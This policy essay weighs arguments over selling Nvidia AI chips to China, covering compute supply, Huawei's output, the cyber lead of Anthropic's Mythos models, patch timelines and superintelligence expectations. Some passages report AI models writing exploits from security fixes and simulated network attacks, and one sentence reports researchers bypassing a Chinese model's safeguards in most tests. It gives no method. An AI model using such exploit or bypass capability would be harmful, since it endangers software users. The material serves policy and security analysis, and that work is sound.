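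Beijing has behaved much as they expected. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a November Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, said the total might be fewer than 200,000 and that officials wanted the companies to use mainly Chinese chips for inference. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

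Chinese companies owned very roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so Beijing was holding back enough chips to raise that total by more than half while its labs complained of a shortage. It may partly have been bargaining for something better. But AsiaOne attributes the limits to concern about dependence on American technology, so Chinese officials seem to take lock-in as seriously as Huang does.

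This supports Huang's account of how lock-in works but weakens his case for selling. The more firmly Nvidia's chips would tie China to American technology, the more reason Beijing has to limit them, and Washington can't make Beijing accept them.

It also matters that Beijing treats training and inference differently. Huang wanted the finished Chinese models that other countries adopt to run best on Nvidia's chips. If Chinese companies have to serve their own customers on Huawei's chips, they will tune their models for those chips, no matter how many H200s they use for training.

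Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export controls, worth over $35 billion at list price, AsiaOne reports. If Beijing lets most of these cards in, CUDA will keep a very large base of users in China.

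Chinese developers have also used American chips without importing them. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that they were working remotely on chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott called this unacceptable, and he may be right about security, but remote access also kept those developers on American technology. November's rule on overseas data centres is likely to push more of them towards Huawei, the effect Huang warned about.

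### Does each chip sold to China leave one fewer for everyone else?

Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, so Mowshowitz argues that every chip sold to China is one that America doesn't get. On this view, selling to China barely increases Nvidia's total sales and mostly moves compute from America to China.

Whether this is true of the H200 depends on what Nvidia could make instead. TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips on closely related versions of the same process, and both use the same generation of high-bandwidth memory and similar advanced packaging. The H200 therefore competes directly with Blackwell for parts. It competes less with Vera Rubin, which uses a 3nm process and newer memory, though the same few companies make both kinds of memory.

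The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong contain enough memory for about 470,000 B200s, since each H200 has 141 GB and each B200 has 180 GB. Those B200s would have about 1.8 times the computing power of the H200s. If the shortage were in processors instead, the gain would be smaller. A B200 needs two processor dies, each about as large as the H200's single die, so the 600,000 dies would make 300,000 B200s with about 1.1 times the computing power. In August, Nvidia warned of shortages of memory components, according to Global News, which makes the first figure more relevant. Mowshowitz's claim holds up well for 2026, and if anything he understated it.

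The argument that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American customers could weaken as Nvidia's newest chips move to other production lines. Patel cited an estimate that AI would use 60% of TSMC's 3nm capacity in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If Nvidia no longer needed the older lines for its best chips, making H200s on them would take fewer chips away from American customers. American companies that are short of electricity might not want H200s anyway, while China has spare power.

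Huang also told Patel that no bottleneck in the supply chain lasts longer than two or three years. If he is right, selling to China would use up scarce supply during the "few critical years" that worried Patel, but the shortage doesn't settle who should supply China in the 2030s. The US rule that opened the way to H200 sales already requires exporters to show that American customers won't have to wait longer. But it can't prevent Nvidia from using scarce parts to make chips that then sit idle, as happened in Hong Kong.

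### Can Nvidia's chips be both better and unnecessary?

Patel thought Huang contradicted himself by claiming both that Nvidia would beat Huawei on quality and that China would manage just as well without Nvidia. Wildeford also objects that if Chinese labs will innovate whatever Washington does, selling them chips doesn't make them loyal.

Huang's answer, that buyers without a better choice take the only one they have, can be read consistently. Suppose a Chinese company can do a job with 100 Nvidia chips, or with 250 Huawei chips and six more months of engineering. If it can buy either, it buys only Nvidia's. If it can't buy Nvidia's, it pays more and waits longer, but still gets the job done. A moderate difference in quality can therefore decide who gets the whole order without changing what the buyer can eventually do.

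But this works only if Huawei has 250 chips to sell. In 2026 Huawei couldn't fill its existing orders, so a company that couldn't buy from Nvidia often had to manage with less compute. Huang never showed that Huawei would make up the difference. He also accepted that selling the chips would send compute to China, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Huawei would have supplied just as much.

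Both the harm and the benefit of selling therefore depend on how many chips Huawei can make. While it can make only a few, Nvidia's chips add a lot to China's compute, and Huawei has none to spare for the foreign markets Huang worries about losing. If Huawei could make plenty, Nvidia's chips would add less and Huawei would be a serious rival abroad, but Beijing would then have even less reason to let Nvidia's chips in.

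## How much does a lead of months matter for security?

Selling Nvidia's chips to China would probably have added to its compute in 2026, and so harmed security. How much harm it did depends on how useful a delay is. Patel's example was hacking, where a few months' delay gives defenders time to repair their software. But a Chinese model came close to Claude Mythos less than five months after Anthropic announced it. By then defenders had confirmed fixes for only a small part of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found in open-source software.

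### What Anthropic announced in April

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, and a programme to give defenders early access to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a model that is better than all but the most skilled people at finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits, the working attacks that use them. One flaw it found was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, and was 16 years old. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

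Anthropic gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Nvidia, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws in their own code and the open-source code they rely on before attackers had a similar model. Security researchers normally keep a flaw secret for 90 days or until about 45 days after a fix comes out, whichever is sooner, so that users have time to update.

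Anthropic had not set the one-month limit that Patel described to Huang, and it warned that securing the world's software might take years. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing and predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

### Can defenders finish in time?

A flaw stops being dangerous only when someone has confirmed and reported it, the maintainer has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Suppose these steps take 14, 14 and 30 days, or 58 days in all. If attackers get a similar model after 30 days, they have 28 days to use the flaw. If they get one after 130 days, users have been safe for 72 days. A lead shorter than 58 days reduces the time attackers have but still leaves them some, and an attacker who can write an exploit in an afternoon doesn't need long.

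The 14 days for the fix comes from Anthropic's update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave two weeks as the average time to fix a serious flaw. Anthropic expected its scans of open-source projects to turn up nearly 3,900 serious flaws. If maintainers could fix 300 a month, they would need 13 months. A lead of four and a half months would be enough to fix about a third of them, and each further month would allow 300 more. Extra lead is therefore worth nothing for a single flaw once everyone has updated, but it is useful when thousands of flaws are waiting to be fixed.

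Maintainers have been much slower than that. By 22 May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Many of the reports were recent, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but others asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 confirmed fixes among 26,153 findings. That is 0.8%, but Anthropic hadn't yet reported most of the findings to anyone. Maintainers had confirmed fixes for about 9% of the roughly 2,300 findings it had reported and not withdrawn.

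Companies that repair their own code did far better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Business customers used a weaker Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The lead helped most where paid engineers could act on what the model found, and least in open-source projects that depend on volunteers.

A security fix can help attackers before users install it. Firefox's developers publish code changes before the updated browser reaches users, and anyone who reads a security fix can work out what it repairs. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The 30 days the example allows for installing a fix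 may therefore be the most dangerous of its 58 days.

### How long did the lead last?

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's model, scored 83.8% (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026)). But one score on a public benchmark is weak evidence.

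Anthropic's own tests are more convincing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company in September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, placed the model slightly below Mythos Preview. A Chinese model has therefore come close to Mythos as it stood in April, though it may not have matched it.

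In October Epoch AI put open-weight models further behind than that. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on an index of cyber tests and found it level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The two estimates are consistent. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from October, which gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Measured from GLM-5.3's launch in August, the lag was four to five months.

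Two government bodies had found similar gaps in July. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two earlier Chinese models and put them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for the open models of 2025 (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of a Claude model from February (CAISI). The lag in general ability was shorter, about three months in December by Raschka's count.

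Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That was premature, because the best open model at the time was level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the jump in cyber ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos was one of the largest AISI had seen. The restriction gave defenders at least the weeks until GLM-5.3 came out.

American labs still lead because they kept improving their models. By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted security professionals. If Chinese models stay several months behind, each new American model gives defenders that long to fix the flaws it can find and older models couldn't. The next Chinese release then exposes any flaws they haven't fixed, and the backlog grows.

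Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that people began calling "Black October". Lambert took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures don't show that attackers were using Chinese models, since a wave of disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws.

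### A thousand hackers or a million?

A simple example shows why Patel worried more about a million AI hackers than a thousand. Suppose one copy needs a day to break into a company's network and there are 50,000 companies worth attacking. A thousand copies would take 50 days, and the remaining companies could be warned after the first few break-ins. A million copies could attack all 50,000 on the first day.

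AISI ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length attempt by GLM-5.2 cost about $46, though the model got only part of the way through. At that price, a million attempts would cost $46 million, which a government could easily afford. It would be more likely to run short of chips than of money, which supports Patel's view that inference compute sets the limit.

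Extra copies help less in the search for new flaws, since the thousandth copy to read the same code mostly finds what the others found. AISI's simulated networks also lacked the active defenders that real networks have, and those defenders can run AI too. Huang made a similar point when he described a future in which thousands of AI agents keep watch over one powerful agent. If he is right, security depends on how many copies each side can run, so America's much larger stock of chips is a real protection that sales to China would reduce.

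Open weights weaken Patel's argument more seriously. Z.ai has published GLM-5.3 for anyone to download, so a criminal gang in any country can run it on any chips the gang can rent or buy, including Nvidia's. The chip controls limit how many copies can run in China, but not elsewhere. Patel's claim about numbers therefore applies mainly to Chinese state hackers, who have good reason to work on machines their government controls.

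### Does every chip count, or has China already crossed the line?

Huang thought China had already passed the threshold for the capability that worried Patel, while Patel denied that there was any key threshold.

GLM-5.3 is good evidence for Huang's view that a Chinese lab could build such a model at all. Most of his critics gave him no credit for this, though the evidence wasn't yet available in April. The model doesn't prove that China's own chips were enough, because Chinese labs also relied on rented American chips and distillation.

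Patel was right about timing and numbers. A delay can be useful even if China has some compute, contrary to Huang's claim that it would need to have "no compute". If Nvidia's chips had let Z.ai finish GLM-5.3 six weeks earlier, defenders fixing 300 serious flaws a month would have fixed about 450 fewer before its release. That matters, but it is much less severe than "we will lose everything", which Huang said Patel believed would follow from giving China any compute at all. Patel denied holding that view, and nothing he said in the interview depends on it.

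Schneider supported Patel on this in ChinaTalk. He doesn't think armed forces would ever stop finding uses for more compute, since demand for compute tends to grow as it becomes more productive.

Huang's better reply was that the same logic would cover microprocessors, memory chips and even electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory. But Huang had exposed a real gap in Patel's argument. "Any extra amount helps" is true of every input to AI, so a government can't use it to decide which ones to restrict. Patel needed to say how much each input adds. AI chips are the obvious candidate for restriction because China is short of them but has plenty of electricity.

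### Is compute like enriched uranium?

Huang called Patel's comparison of compute with enriched uranium "lousy" and "illogical". Mowshowitz complains that Huang gave no argument for this, but Huang gave a one-sentence argument a little later: "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves."

The objection is fair, because refusing to sell a material works best when the buyer has no other source, and China makes AI chips, though not enough to meet its needs. But the strength of the objection depends on how many it can make, since a country that makes some of what it needs still gains from buying the rest.

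The comparison with uranium has a problem that neither man raised, which is that uranium has a threshold. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly the amount from which a country might make a bomb, so a country with one kilogram gains little from a second. In this respect, uranium is closer to Huang's picture of compute than to Patel's.

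Countries also trade enriched uranium. Power stations run on fuel with a few per cent of uranium-235, American companies export it, and international inspectors check that buyers don't divert it. Governments allow trade in this weaker grade, under inspection, but not in the stronger one. The January rule on the H200 similarly sets a performance limit, but it has no equivalent of the inspectors, and buyers can use the same chip to answer customers' questions or to look for software flaws. Patel's analogy therefore supports selling performance-limited chips to buyers whose use of them someone can check, but nobody yet has a dependable way to do that.

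### How the scorers weighed the lead

Smith, who found Patel's argument coherent but "not necessarily a slam-dunk", sees the lead in military terms. He thinks China is better at making physical weapons such as drones, and that an American edge in hacking could help balance that.

Schneider doubts that such an edge would last. He thinks a new military technology has its greatest effect when it first appears, and that an advantage in software fades especially fast. Armed forces can respond to AI hacking by cutting important networks off from the internet or returning to hardwired communications. He also says that no future version of Mythos will keep the Strait of Hormuz open. These are good reasons not to treat hacking as decisive in a war, but they apply less to hospitals, banks and water companies, which can't easily disconnect. A lead would provide time to rebuild their networks. Schneider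 did agree with Patel about the million hackers.

Mowshowitz thinks the case against selling chips to China is strong even if AI remains an ordinary technology, and "overwhelming" for anyone who expects superintelligence. Wildeford, whose reply he reprints, wrote that keeping a lead in the critical period, "even 12-18 months", was the whole point of the controls. The lead in cyber capabilities has turned out to be about half that or less. Either the controls have achieved less than Wildeford hoped, or a lead of five or six months has to be enough to justify them.

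### Would talking to China work better?

Huang's answer to the danger was dialogue with China about what not to use AI for. Patel never argued against this, and a country can negotiate while it restricts chips. But Huang offered dialogue as "the way to solve that problem", so his argument requires it to work well enough to make the chip controls unnecessary.

Mowshowitz favours talks but calls this answer hopelessly naive. China already denies carrying out cyberattacks and, in his view, ignores any understanding against them, so a new promise would need verification. That would require, at least, monitoring what users ask the models to do. He also thinks agreeing not to build a capability is easier than agreeing not to use it. Open models make the problem worse because North Korea could download the same model and ignore the rule, even if Beijing kept its word and enforced it at home.

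Schneider also calls Huang naive. He writes that Barack Obama tried to negotiate limits on hacking with Xi Jinping at Sunnylands, and that the truce "lasted maybe three months". Obama did raise the subject at Sunnylands, in California, in June 2013, but the two leaders didn't reach an agreement until they met in Washington in September 2015, after the United States had threatened sanctions. Each government promised not to hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, but the agreement didn't cover ordinary spying.

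Accounts differ on whether three months is right. CrowdStrike, Alperovitch's company at the time, reported Chinese intrusions into American firms beginning the day after the agreement. But the security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, although the decline began in 2014, before Obama and Xi reached their agreement. By late 2018, American officials were saying publicly that China was breaking the deal. The record is therefore somewhat better than Schneider suggests. It supports a limited kind of agreement that covers something victims can detect and carries a penalty, but Huang proposed neither a means of detection nor a penalty.

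The two governments have started talking about AI since the interview. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement mentioned this agreement, Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Huang was right that such talks were missing in April and that both sides might want them. But a promise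 about military decisions would not cover a hacking group that uses AI to break into a power company in peacetime.

Chinese labs may be more willing to take precautions than Huang's critics assumed. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security firms evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed it was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). A shared rule on testing before release could build on this precedent, and labs could show that they were following it.

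But two weeks is short compared with the 58 days in the earlier example, and the precautions were weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Once a lab has published a model's weights, anyone can remove the remaining safeguards, and neither the lab nor its government can recall the copies.

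## Do the verdicts depend on beliefs about superintelligence or on Huang's motives?

The case against selling chips to China doesn't require a belief in superintelligence, though that belief makes it much stronger. It doesn't depend on Huang's motives either. His motives are a good reason to check his facts, but they don't make his arguments wrong.

### Krishnan's claim

Sriram Krishnan, who joined the Trump White House in 2025 as an adviser on AI, wrote that reactions to the interview followed "directly" from whether people expected the leading labs to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence in the next few years. AGI usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Krishnan thought the labs would get there, if at all, through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. In his post, which Mowshowitz reprints,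 he said that people who expected this would probably sympathise with Patel and the rest with Huang, and he asked to hear from anyone who didn't fit.

Experts on both sides of the policy had already said something similar. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) quotes a January article by Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser. They asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. If superintelligence is achievable, they would tighten the controls as far as the government can enforce them. Brookings agreed that this was the right question, but said AI was levelling off and supported looser controls.

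The scorers fit Krishnan's pattern less well. Schneider sided with Patel, but he writes in ChinaTalk that wars will depend on large quantities of physical weapons "for a long time to come", which someone expecting superintelligence in a few years would be unlikely to say. His argument relies only on Huang's own optimism. If AI is five years from "understanding the biological machine", as Huang has said, Schneider thinks it is also five years from startling new weapons.

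Smith warns readers about Mowshowitz's focus on superintelligence, and he scores the debate against Huang without relying on it. He doesn't say when he expects superintelligence, so he isn't a clear exception to Krishnan's rule. But his main objection, that Huang contradicts himself about China's compute, doesn't depend on further progress in AI.

In Mowshowitz's summary, Ball argues that after Mythos, people can reject Huang's case without believing in AGI. They need only believe that AI has important strategic effects, which it already does. Ball does think expectations explain one of Huang's mistakes. Huang told Patel that when Anthropic was looking for early investors, he hadn't understood how much money it would need. Ball replied that the Biden officials whom Huang considers clueless about technology would have understood this better, because they took the labs' ambitions seriously.

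Exceptions in the other direction are harder to find. Teortaxes, who defended Huang's judgement, calls him a "Singularity Kingmaker", which suggests a belief that AI will transform the world, though it may be only a flourish. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes seriously the possibility that AI will kill everyone. It argues that if superintelligence is close, it is too late for chip production policy to help, and if it is far off, using AI well matters more than controlling production. But after readers objected, its author added that export controls probably would matter. It makes sense to treat export controls differently from production policy, because a ban on sales takes effect at once, while a new factory takes years to build.

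Krishnan may well be right about most listeners' sympathies. But people can care about the security risks because of what they expect from superintelligence, and still think Huang argued badly for other reasons.

### Mowshowitz's three cases

In his reply to Krishnan, Mowshowitz considers different expectations about superintelligence. If it is plausible within about ten years, he finds Huang's case "completely unconvincing". He says other arguments against the controls might have some merit, but calls them "galaxy brain takes", meaning arguments too clever to trust.

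This condition is much easier to meet than Krishnan's, because something quite unlikely can still be "plausible". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of chip sales to China is worth $20 billion to the United States, there is a 10% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and the sales make China one percentage point more likely to get there first if it arrives. If coming second would cost the United States $50 trillion, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.01 × $50 trillion, or $50 billion, and the sales are a bad deal. With a 1% chance of superintelligence, the expected loss is $5 billion, and the sales are a good deal. The answer depends just as much on how much the sales would change China's chance of getting there first, which nobody knows.

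Mowshowitz thinks that if superintelligence isn't plausible within ten years, readers should be more open to Huang's arguments but still reject them. He relies heavily on the shortage of chips, which means a chip sold to China is one that America doesn't get. He also argues that Nvidia has long charged less than buyers would pay. A buyer who pays $30,000 for a chip worth $50,000 to them gains $20,000, and Mowshowitz would rather American companies had that gain. Finally, he thinks China could use its extra compute to design better chips and lithography machines, so selling chips now could lose Nvidia the market that Huang wants to keep.

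The shortage argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, but it works only while the shortage lasts. Mowshowitz accepts this, and suggests that Nvidia might sell its surplus to China once it can meet Western demand. After that, he would need another reason to treat chips differently from the many other American products that make Chinese companies more productive, since trade usually benefits both countries. The clearest reason is military, and AI hacking is already one example. His argument about chip design is not fully independent of the first case, because it matters a great deal only if AI greatly speeds up chip design, which would be a modest form of recursive self-improvement.

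The middle case therefore holds for 2026, when chips are scarce and AI can already find serious software flaws. It is weaker for the 2030s if chips become plentiful and defenders keep up.

Brookings makes the best argument against Mowshowitz on this point. It says that without superintelligence, strict controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips replace theirs. But its article, published on 26 February, said that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and that there had been no dramatic breakthroughs, and Anthropic announced Mythos less than six weeks later. Brookings also treated superintelligence as the only serious reason for strict controls, so it didn't consider whether a model well short of it could be dangerous enough to justify them.

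In Mowshowitz's last case, superintelligence isn't plausible, and it doesn't much matter who has most of the compute or whose models and applications people use. He finds Huang's arguments strong "then and only then", because America might as well make money from the chips. He says anyone who believes this should also bet against Nvidia's shares, and that existing models have already ruled this case out.

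The remark about shares goes too far. Smartphones have been enormously profitable, yet few people think national security depends on which country has the most of them. Someone could sensibly own Nvidia shares and expect the same of AI. Mythos is better evidence against that view than the share price, because it found thousands of ways to break into computers.

### What does Huang expect from AI?

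Huang can't use the last case, because he thinks AI will change almost everything. Huxiu's *黄仁勋接受纽约时报专访* (2026), a Chinese account of his September interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, reports that he called AI a new industrial revolution that will reach every industry. He also said in the interview that the world might need a billion times as much computing as before, with hundreds of billions of AI agents using it, according to Wallstreetcn's *黄仁勋* (2026).

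Huang even says that AGI has arrived, though he based this on a narrow reading of a question. In March, Fridman asked him how long it would take AI to start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*). Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman hadn't said the company must last, so an app that was briefly popular would count. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

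Huang made similar remarks at the All-In Summit in September, according to Wallstreetcn's *黄仁勋发声* (2026). He agreed that AGI had arrived and said AI was already superintelligent in some narrow fields. His example was a self-driving car that has a tenth as many accidents as human drivers and doesn't need to know how to make an omelette.

Huang also accepts that recursive self-improvement is happening and speeding up. He told Klein that computing has always worked this way, since engineers use software to design computers, which then run the software used to design the next ones. He sees no reason for the process to run out of control, because a company can test each new version before releasing it.

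Taken literally, Krishnan's rule fails for Huang, who believes in AGI but opposes strict chip controls. However, Huang doesn't expect a sudden jump that leaves one country permanently ahead. Krishnan allowed for "some definition of all three" terms, so whether Huang is an exception depends on how they are defined. Huang's views fit Mowshowitz's middle case, where AI is extremely important but the contest goes on for decades.

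Huang was firmest with Klein about the danger of losing control of AI. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that he described containing AI agents and aligning them with their makers' intentions as engineering problems. If labs can't contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". He backed outside safety auditors. But he thought Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was irresponsible to put the chance of AI destroying society at 10% without a scientific basis.

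Huang could be right about all of this without having answered Patel, who was worried about people using AI to attack other people. Huang told Klein that AI has no will of its own, but it doesn't need one if a hacker chooses the target. His advice to labs not to release unsafe products is close to what Anthropic did with Mythos in April. Patel argued that Anthropic was able to wait because it was ahead. Huang says American liability law already punishes companies for unsafe products, but it would do little to stop a foreign government's hackers.

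### Does it matter that Huang sells chips?

Several people Mowshowitz quotes or mentions thought the interview exposed Huang's motives. Daniel Eth and Connor Williams called his arguments amoral and purely about money. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous poster, wrote that Huang "simply does not care about the truth" and wants to sell as many chips as possible.

Their best evidence is an exchange about Chinese models. Huang told Patel that it was "good news" if a company developed a model that ran best on American technology, and "bad news" if the world's models ran best on foreign hardware. Mowshowitz concludes that Huang would welcome the best model in the world being Chinese, as long as it ran on Nvidia's chips. The exchange shows that hardware matters a lot to Huang. But he said a little later that it would not be good for a Chinese lab to reach the next Mythos first, so hardware can't be all he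 cares about.

Huang argued in his defence that Nvidia's interests are part of America's. "Do you consider me part of the United States?" he asked Patel, who said yes. He also wanted Patel to agree that any extra sale by the American technology industry is beneficial. Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable starting assumption when nothing else is known about a sale. Here much more is known, including what the buyer could do with the product.

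A seller's interest matters when listeners have to take his word for something. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that Huawei has shipped millions of AI chips. If a neutral analyst would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, hearing it from the analyst should raise the listener's estimate to 90%. If Huang would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, hearing it from him should raise the estimate only to 60%.

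Huang's praise for Huawei helped his case, because the more chips Huawei had, the less harm Nvidia's sales would seem to do. It is therefore less believable than most praise for a competitor, which goes against the speaker's interest. His admission that sales would add to China's compute deserves more trust, because it hurt his case.

Listeners can check the steps of an argument for themselves, whatever the speaker's motives. Huang's interest in selling Nvidia's chips affects how far to trust him, but not whether moving a model from those chips to Huawei's takes months of work.

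Some of the criticisms would collapse if Huang had nothing to gain, but most would not.

| Criticism | Who made it | Does it depend on Huang's motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang cares only about selling chips | Alperovitch, Eth, Williams | Yes |
| He doesn't care whether his claims are true | Tenobrus | Yes |
| Government, not the seller, should decide | William Buckskin | Yes, but Huang could still be right about the policy |
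| The 60% figure misleads because it counts chips | Stapp | No, though Stapp's claim that Huang knew this is about his honesty |
| China's spare electricity makes extra chips more useful | Theo Bearman, Wildeford | No |
| Selling chips won't buy loyalty if China will innovate anyway | Wildeford | No |
| China can't be both short of compute and well supplied | Smith | No |
| Armed forces can always use more compute | Schneider | No |

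Buckskin, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, makes the best argument from Huang's motives. He likes Huang but thinks Huang would sell out the country for his investors, and says "this is exactly why we have government". A chief executive's job is to look after the company, so it makes sense for someone else to weigh the security risk. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He doesn't much mind Huang wanting to sell to anyone who will buy, but objects to Huang misleading people to get permission.

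Huang questioned motives too, complaining that the controls benefit "one company". Anthropic may gain if its Chinese rivals are short of chips, but that doesn't answer Patel's argument, just as Nvidia's profits don't answer Huang's. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI, Google and xAI would benefit in the same way.

### Kinder explanations

Huang may believe what he says. Schneider calls national security his "willful blind spot". Huang spent decades selling chips to gamers and later to bitcoin miners, and had little reason to deal with Washington. He hoped his chips would one day advance science. Now they do, and Schneider thinks it must infuriate him to see security officials get in the way. Huang's doubts about superintelligence also seem sincere, because they cost Nvidia money when it missed the chance to invest in Anthropic.

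Teortaxes goes further and treats Huang's refusal to think like a loser as a useful part of a method by which Huang predicts events no worse than his critics do. Mowshowitz sees the refusal as a flaw. He thinks that when Huang said the "loser premise makes no sense to me", he rejected the premise because it would make him a loser.

Huang's advice to Fridman shows why both of them have a point. He recommends starting something new in the belief that it will go perfectly, without imagining all the setbacks: "You don't wanna simulate all that in advance." This approach can help a founder, whose confidence may keep a company going long enough to succeed, but it is a poor way to judge a security risk, because that requires imagining what could go wrong.

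Witt, Huang's biographer, told Pogue that Huang seems almost to be "auditioning new ideas" in interviews, and Witt likes him for it. Huang told Fridman that he similarly reasons aloud in meetings, so that people can object to a particular step instead of having to reject the conclusion.

But Huang also told Fridman that he is "fairly certain" of most of what he says in public, because it affects other people. By April, he had already been making his case on China for at least a year. When Patel objected to the claim that Nvidia's chips were both better and unnecessary, Huang told him that it was "obviously true".

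## Should the United States keep the chip controls?

The evidence up to December 2026 favours keeping the chip controls for now. China is short of AI chips, Huawei can't make up the shortage, and the limited sales that Washington allowed in 2026 did little to keep Chinese developers on American technology. But the shortage may not last into the 2030s, and the controls achieve less when chips reach China despite them. "Keeping the controls" can also mean several policies, since even Huang accepts some limits.

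### How the H200 sales went

US policy in 2026 was a compromise that let China buy Nvidia's older Hopper chips but not its Blackwells. The January rule set a limit of 21,000 on total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The H200, a Hopper chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The B200, a Blackwell, performs 2,250 trillion and scores 36,000, and its memory bandwidth also exceeds the rule's limit.

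This is close to what Huang says he wants. In his written statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he said the newest chips should always go to America first and that no other country should be able to get as many.

No H200s had reached China by April, but Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in its third quarter, Deccan Chronicle reports. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, with about 8% as much computing power as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. If the government's 25% fee applied to all these sales, it would have raised $600 million.

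On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China, although the US government had approved the sales. Huang had resigned five days earlier, after news reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer under investigation. The board reinstated him on 23 November. He denies giving her confidential information, and the Chinese government says the allegations that she spied for China are baseless.

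The compromise satisfied neither side. Beijing kept most of the chips out, so Huang got little of the lock-in he wanted and the sales did less harm than Patel feared. The American rule would have allowed far more chips in. In his June testimony supporting the controls, Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress that Huawei's output in 2026 will equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, a Blackwell chip. An H200 equals between a quarter and two fifths of a B300, depending on the method of comparison, so the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would equal 150,000 to 240,000 B300s. That is probably more than Huawei will make all year.

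Washington can't count on China to keep limiting its own chip imports. If Beijing stopped, the same American policy could have a much larger effect on China's compute.

### How much gets through anyway?

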